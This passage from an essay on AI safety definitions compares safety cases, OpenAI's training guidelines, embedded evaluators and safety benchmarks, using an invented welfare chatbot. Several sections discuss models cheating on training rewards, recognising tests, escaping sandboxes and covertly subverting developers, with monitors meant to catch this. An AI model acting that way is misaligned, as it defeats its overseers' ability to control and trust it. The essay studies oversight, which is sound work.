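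"Balanced" means a company has to consider safety together with values such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy. If it read every customer's messages to catch a few criminals, it would have to explain why the gain in safety justified the loss of privacy. Fairness remains a separate ethical principle, so Habli and colleagues can include discrimination in the overall argument without calling it a safety harm. A bank that followed their approach would have to address its chatbot's bad advice in Spanish under either safety or fairness.

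"Integrated" means linking technical claims to their consequences for people. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. If a patient already has high blood pressure, doctors do not want the software to recommend a drug that raises it. Engineers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, and the safety case should connect that penalty to the danger to the patient. "Grounded" means keeping to established safety practice, such as analysing hazards and matching the precautions to the risk.

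On 28 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face came to light, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for a much narrower kind of safety case. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover how the company or its customers use the models.

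A case under these guidelines would have to address three technical safeguards: training that does not reward bad behaviour, containment, and live monitoring. For example, the company would look for training exercises in which a model could score highly by cheating. It would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition at which it would block further progress. It would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

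The proposal is unusually specific about who can object. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, another member of the team would write a "dissent report" looking for holes in the argument, and the people responsible for the run would have to answer it. In the worked example above, this person could point out that real escapes may be harder to detect than simulated ones. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. If staff did not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case was valid, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

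OpenAI's proposal therefore has clearer stopping rules than many general statements about safety, but it considers fewer harms than Habli and colleagues' BIG argument. The narrower scope is partly reasonable. A training run has no customers, so the most urgent danger is that an agent will escape or learn to deceive people. But training can also create problems that appear later, for instance if the company rewards good answers mainly in English. The BIG argument would require somebody to consider such problems, but OpenAI's guidelines, as reported, would not.

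The two approaches also differ over who judges the risk. Habli and colleagues want the people a system affects, or representatives such as regulators, to take part in decisions about trade-offs. Under OpenAI's guidelines, company executives hold the vetoes. They know the technology well, but they would bear the commercial cost of stopping a run.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, which leaves OpenAI some discretion over which ones the group sees. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

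### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Two sets of promises in September 2026 were meant to bring in outsiders. One was a voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, so an auditor who examined only those would mostly find out whether the company had followed them. To judge whether the procedures were good enough, the auditor would need an outside standard.

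The other promise was Dario Amodei's commitment on 12 September that Anthropic would host independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Staff of the first three co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, an overlap that shows how small the pool of qualified assessors still is.

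Apollo's terms are the most informative. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its announcement that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team has to judge four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert
- demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion
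- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Apollo can check the claim about internal use against OpenAI's records, if the records are complete and the attempts were recognisable. To check the claim about tests, Apollo has to judge whether the tests were demanding enough and whether the models recognised them as tests. Even if all four claims are true, OpenAI still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment also leaves out fraud, emotional dependence and most of the other harms that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

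OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are much better than those of the HireVue audit, in which readers could not tell how much the company had influenced the wording, but they still give OpenAI some control over what the public learns from its staff.

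Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but he says the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee who wanted to report a manager for ignoring alerts.

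OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, but Altman's pledge is a separate promise, and an auditor could find that OpenAI had broken it while still meeting the accord's commitments.

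Apollo's assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It lasts for months, and the team can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But an AAL-2 auditor would also look at governance records and interview staff in several departments, including security, policy and product.

### Proposals for a common standard

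OpenAI has also proposed standards that could apply to every frontier developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report from September, describes a common technical basis for measuring abilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are adequate. The standards could give auditors some of the criteria they lack. But OpenAI said it was not proposing a licensing or approval system for models, or compulsory checks before release. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law.

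Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The burden of proof would be on the developer, as in a safety case. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

OpenAI proposed to base the thresholds on several evaluations, chiefly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at planning a cyberattack without its perplexity changing. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, but outsiders could not verify them because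 the company calculated them on its own internal code. An auditor with access to that code could repeat the calculation at OpenAI. For a shared threshold to mean the same thing at Anthropic, the auditor would also have to run the same code on the same text there.

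## One system under several tests, and how tests change the definition

In an invented case, a city uses a chatbot to decide claims for welfare benefits. In one year, 10,000 Spanish speakers and 10,000 English speakers who are entitled to a benefit apply for it. The chatbot approves 94% of the Spanish speakers and 97% of the English speakers, so it wrongly refuses 600 Spanish speakers and 300 English speakers. The city's staff can see these refusals but cannot override them. A red team has tried 300 times to make the chatbot help with weapons, hacking or fraud, and has failed every time. An auditor has confirmed that the developer followed its own safety policy.

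People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the chatbot is safe, depending on how they define safety.

| Definition | Harm | Object | Threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, as in the British and American institutes' remits since 2025 | Help with weapons, hacking or fraud | The chatbot and its filters | No usable help | 300 failed attempts | Safe, as far as anyone has tested |
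| Catastrophic Conception | Catastrophe from future systems | Advanced AI | None stated | None collected | Not an AI safety question |
| Equal approval, borrowed from American hiring practice | A lower approval rate for one group | The chatbot's decisions | Approval ratio of at least 0.8 | Ratio of 0.97 | Pass |
| Equal error | More wrongful refusals in one group | The chatbot's decisions | Error ratio of at most 1.25, if the city chose that limit | Ratio of 2 | Fail |
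| The White House's first principle of 2022 | Harm from an unsafe or ineffective system | The system in realistic use | At least as good as what it replaces | The human clerks' error rate, which nobody recorded | Unknown |
| Engineers' definition | Illness, hunger or severe distress after a refusal | The chatbot, the staff and their procedures | A risk that the city and the claimants judge tolerable | 900 wrongful refusals and no override | Unsafe, unless they accept that risk |
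| Safety Conception | Any harm, including lost money | Any AI system | None, because it defines a field of research | All of the above | Fixing the refusals is AI safety work |
| Compliance | A broken promise | The developer | The developer's own policy | The auditor's report | Pass |

The two fairness tests give opposite results from the same decisions. Dividing 94% by 97% gives an approval ratio of 0.97, while dividing the error rates, 6% by 3%, gives 2. When a program approves nearly everyone, the approval ratio stays close to 1 even if the program refuses one group much more often than another. The approval rate for Spanish speakers could fall to 77.6% before the ratio reached 0.8, and the chatbot would then be wrongly refusing them more than seven times as often as English speakers. But the error ratio can exaggerate a small problem. It would still be 2 if the chatbot wrongly refused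 only 60 Spanish speakers and 30 English speakers.

Letting staff override refusals could help far more people than a small improvement in either ratio. If staff caught 80% of the mistakes in both groups, the number of people wrongly refused would fall from 900 to 180. The error ratio would still be 2, and the red team and the auditor would report the same results as before.

The city could truthfully announce that experts had failed to misuse its chatbot, that approval rates differed by only three percentage points, and that an auditor had confirmed compliance. A claimant's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that the city wrongly refuses Spanish speakers twice as often and gives its staff no way to help them. The city's choice of tests strongly affects which account the public hears.

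### Choosing a test to fit a definition

On one view, the definition of safety comes before the test. Someone with authority decides which harms matter, and testers then find or build a way to detect them. A city council would hire a red team if it were worried about fraud, or compare error rates if it were worried about discrimination. OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity fits this view. When the company no longer trusted a public hacking test, it kept its Critical threshold and built another test.

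Social scientists' audit studies, which test for discrimination, seem to have begun in a similar way. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), these studies came out of a tradition of social justice and participatory action, and researchers often worked with communities.

Researchers still develop new tests as their ideas of harm widen to include effects that existing tests do not capture well. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) presents a platform for evaluating how AI affects people, including behaviour that may influence users as they interact with a model. A test of an isolated ability would miss these effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person and an AI system can accomplish together, instead of judging only the model's answers.

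### When the available tests supply the definition

The opposite view is that tests redefine safety as whatever people can measure, report or buy. Suppose the city needs evidence of safety before a launch date. Contractors offer red-teaming and compliance audits, but none offers to follow refused claimants for a year. The city buys what is available and publishes the results under the heading "Safety", and another city copies the contract. Both cities then stop counting wrongful refusals as a safety problem, although nobody decided that they were unimportant.

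A review of 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, shows that easily measured harms dominate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) defined AI safety broadly as work to prevent or mitigate harm from AI. Yet 170 of the benchmarks tested only for known risks, using predetermined triggers such as a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipated, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A pass rate was the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. On a pass/fail test, refusing someone a $20 travel grant would count the same as refusing someone else the money for a month's rent.

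A pass rate also doesn't show how often people will encounter a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, so the estimated frequency of failures among all requests is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one in 90,000. Hateful or toxic requests made up 0.14%, which gives about one in 15,000. The refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about six. (The published figures for violent and sexual content match this formula only if the reader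 swaps their shares of requests.) These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as test requests.

The review shows that the tests cover less than the definition Yu and colleagues used, but it doesn't establish that the tests caused anyone to narrow a definition. The benchmarks' creators may have had a narrower idea of safety from the start.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute provides some evidence of change over time. In 2023 the American standards agency NIST published a broad framework that covered organisations as well as technology, but later work by NIST and the American AI institute concentrated on technical problems. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 before release, they mainly used existing industry-standard benchmarks. The essay attributes this technical focus partly to governments'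 deference to companies, whose staff are mostly technical experts. It warns of "regulatory managerialism", in which regulators adopt the management practices of the firms they oversee.

The same essay also contains evidence for the first view. Guidance issued by the Biden administration and reissued by the Trump administration requires American federal agencies to assess particular uses of AI, including the people and organisations involved. An agency that assessed the benefits chatbot this way would have good reason to ask why staff cannot override a refusal. Officials can therefore require a wider assessment even when testing the model alone would be easier.

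Testers also tend to report results from whichever version of a product is easiest to access. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that a model's output depends on how the tester accesses the model and whether the model can search the web. Many benchmarks report only accuracy and use an API, a connection for software developers that ordinary users seldom see. The city could therefore publish an excellent score for a version of the chatbot that no claimant uses.

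The market for audits may narrow definitions further. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The EU's law requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes without specifying how. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional auditing firms may fill this gap with standard procedures, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines may keep more ambitious methods from being used. A firm with many clients has reason to prefer a procedure it can repeat. This was a forecast based on the laws, consultation responses and the services firms advertised, not on completed audits.

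Once buyers and investors treat a high score as success, developers have a reason to raise that score. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks influence research priorities and investment in this way. If the city rewarded a high score on a benchmark that tests whether the system applies the benefit rules correctly, the developer would have little reason to find out whether refused claimants gave up, borrowed money or lost their homes.

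### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily companies could use existing benchmarks to present a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which weights the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results.

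Next they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
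| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have used to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

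About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no separate work on safety, and report a higher safety score. Ren and colleagues suggest that this happens because companies want good publicity, researchers want grants for safety work, and people tend to assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety.

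One of their examples fits the second view especially well. The bias benchmark BBQ contains ambiguous questions, which test for stereotypes, and questions with a clear answer, which serve as a comparison. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported these scores as a measure of safety, which the benchmark's creators had not intended.

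But an improvement can protect people even if it comes from greater capability. If a better model reduced the city's wrongful refusals from 900 to 300, 600 more people would get their money, and they would have no reason to care whether the developer had set out to improve safety. Ren and colleagues define AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general advances in capability. That definition can help a funder avoid paying for work on problems that larger models will solve anyway, but it is a poor guide for a city choosing a chatbot because it excludes some of the improvements that would help claimants most.

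This definition also makes the meaning of safety depend unusually directly on a test. Whether a subject belongs to AI safety depends on a correlation, which may change with the next generation of models. Ren and colleagues accept this and expect the list of safety problems to change over time. Their figures come from models available in 2024, so the exact correlations may no longer hold.

The same study shows why measurement is useful. More capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that published those results could not claim that greater capability improved safety across the board. Ren and colleagues also used measurements as evidence for their complaint about the other benchmarks.

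### Chen's argument against the safety banner

In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, the policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, responded to Kamala Harris's call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". He thought it was smart politics to bring civil-rights advocates and people worried about extinction together under the banner of safety. But he feared it would turn disputes about surveillance, workers' loss of power and data extraction into administrative tasks, so better benchmarks would not satisfy him.

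Chen bases this fear on a history of American policing by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this phrase made state violence seem legitimate as long as officials followed proper procedure. The goal then changed from ending violence to modernising the police. In AI policy, Chen expects that activists may be left with "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation".

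An audit of the benefits chatbot could likewise help the city reduce errors without anyone asking whether software should decide these claims. In Chen's account, politicians choose a broad word, officials turn it into tests, and the tests then limit what people think they can demand.

Chen draws his warning from history, and his article doesn't show that the same thing has happened with AI. He also agrees that AI should be safe and that people in civil society, universities and government are making it safer. Technical evidence can also support a structural challenge, and campaigners can use it in court, as they did over Idaho's welfare cuts. A lawyer who wants the city to return decisions to human staff would have a stronger case if she cited the 600 wrongful refusals than if she objected to automation in general. The figure would help her much less if the city's rules allowed her to ask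 only for a better chatbot.

### Red-teaming as a display of control

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies' safety claims became acceptable because of routines for managing risk, not because the underlying tools could guarantee safety. They draw on the idea of "securitisation" from security studies, particularly Didier Bigo's work on how such routines allow organisations to make claims about security.

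The most common method for making a model behave as its developers intend is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its predictions to train the original model. The people may be inconsistent, the second model may learn the wrong pattern from their rankings, and nobody can rank answers to every possible request. Red-teamers look for the remaining problems, but they cannot test every request either. Spelda and Stritecky compare this with ordinary software, where a program with 40 successive yes-or-no choices can have 2^40, or about a trillion, paths. A tester who checks a sample of them has to assume that the rest are similar.

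Governments still want assurance, so in its absence companies offer announcements, research programmes and further rounds of training and red-teaming. Spelda and Stritecky see this as managing public unease about private companies developing powerful AI, and think Feffer and colleagues' phrase "security theater" fits. They conclude that these practices changed the public image of AI safety and prepared the way for President Biden's 2023 executive order, which in their reading accepted the practices as sufficient.

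Spelda and Stritecky's technical argument is strong, but a practice can lack guarantees without being a mere display. Engineers do not guarantee that a brake will never fail, and IEC 61508 sets target failure rates instead. The claim about the executive order is weaker. The order described red-teaming as a way to find flaws, which does not imply that it is sufficient. Spelda and Stritecky consider that the order may have come from a successful partnership between government and industry, but they offer no direct evidence about how officials made the decision.

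Red-teaming and similar tests also produce results that companies don't want. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. A resident could find out whether the city's red team was mainly for show by asking what the city would have done if one of the 300 attempts had succeeded. If the city had set no limit and given nobody the power to delay the launch, the exercise would have done little except reassure people.

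As a remedy, Spelda and Stritecky propose using smaller models for narrow tasks and involving more of the people affected. They mention LinkedIn's model for matching candidates with jobs, which performed about as well as or better than larger general models. If the city used a small model that only assessed entitlement to benefits, it would have far fewer behaviours to test. Claimants could help choose the test cases, and the testers could spend more of their time on wrongful refusals.

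### Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics who called auditing a "ritual of verification", described this problem in *The Audit Society* (1999 edition). He argues that political demands for accountability greatly expanded auditing, but that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine. According to LSE's summary of his research, organisations introduced quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable".

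This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the developer's policy requires staff to review every refusal, because an auditor can easily check that from the records. Staff open each case and tick a box, but the reviews cannot help anyone because staff have no power to override the chatbot. The auditor finds that they reviewed every refusal and the developer passes, so "human review" has come to mean that a record of a review exists.

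*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to criticism that Power had not explained how such effects persist. He answers with a model of the audit trail, the records that allow an auditor to reconstruct what people did. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* develops this model and argues that the audit trail also shapes people's habits and attitudes. In the city, employees who spend every day completing review forms may come to see completing the forms as their job.

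However, the same records could expose the problem, because a second auditor could use them to find that staff had reversed no refusals. Without the records, the city could say that staff were dealing with mistakes informally, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. Power's account is a good reason to ask what happened after each review, but it doesn't justify ending the record-keeping.

### How to tell which way influence runs

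Both views can be right at different times. Vecchione and colleagues report that some scholars think audit studies gradually moved away from their original aims of social justice and participation. In their account, later researchers kept using the test but paid less attention to the purpose it was designed for.

Tests have not completely replaced independent ideas of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common theme in the papers whose arguments they analysed was the need for safety claims to earn "evidential authority". It appeared in about three-quarters of both the ethics papers and the safety papers. A researcher who complains that a benchmark doesn't measure safety must have an idea of safety that did not come from the benchmark.

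The renaming of the British institute provides one way to compare the two views. If its publications on bias declined only after its remit changed, the new definition probably changed the tests. If it had published little on bias before then, the new remit mostly described what the staff were already doing, which fits the second view.

How an organisation responds when a test stops working is another clue. OpenAI replaced a hacking test it no longer trusted, which fits the first view. If a company instead dropped a harm from its safety reports because the only convenient test had become useless, that would support the second view.

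An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Suppose 100 cities plan to buy benefits chatbots. Researchers ask officials in each city which harms they consider most serious, then give 50 randomly chosen cities a free tool for measuring wrongful refusals. Later, they read the safety requirements in all 100 cities' contracts. If officials choose tests to fit their definition of safety, their original priorities should predict the requirements, and the tool should make little difference. If the available tests shape the definition, cities with the tool should be more likely to set a limit on wrongful refusals, even where officials had not considered them a safety problem before.
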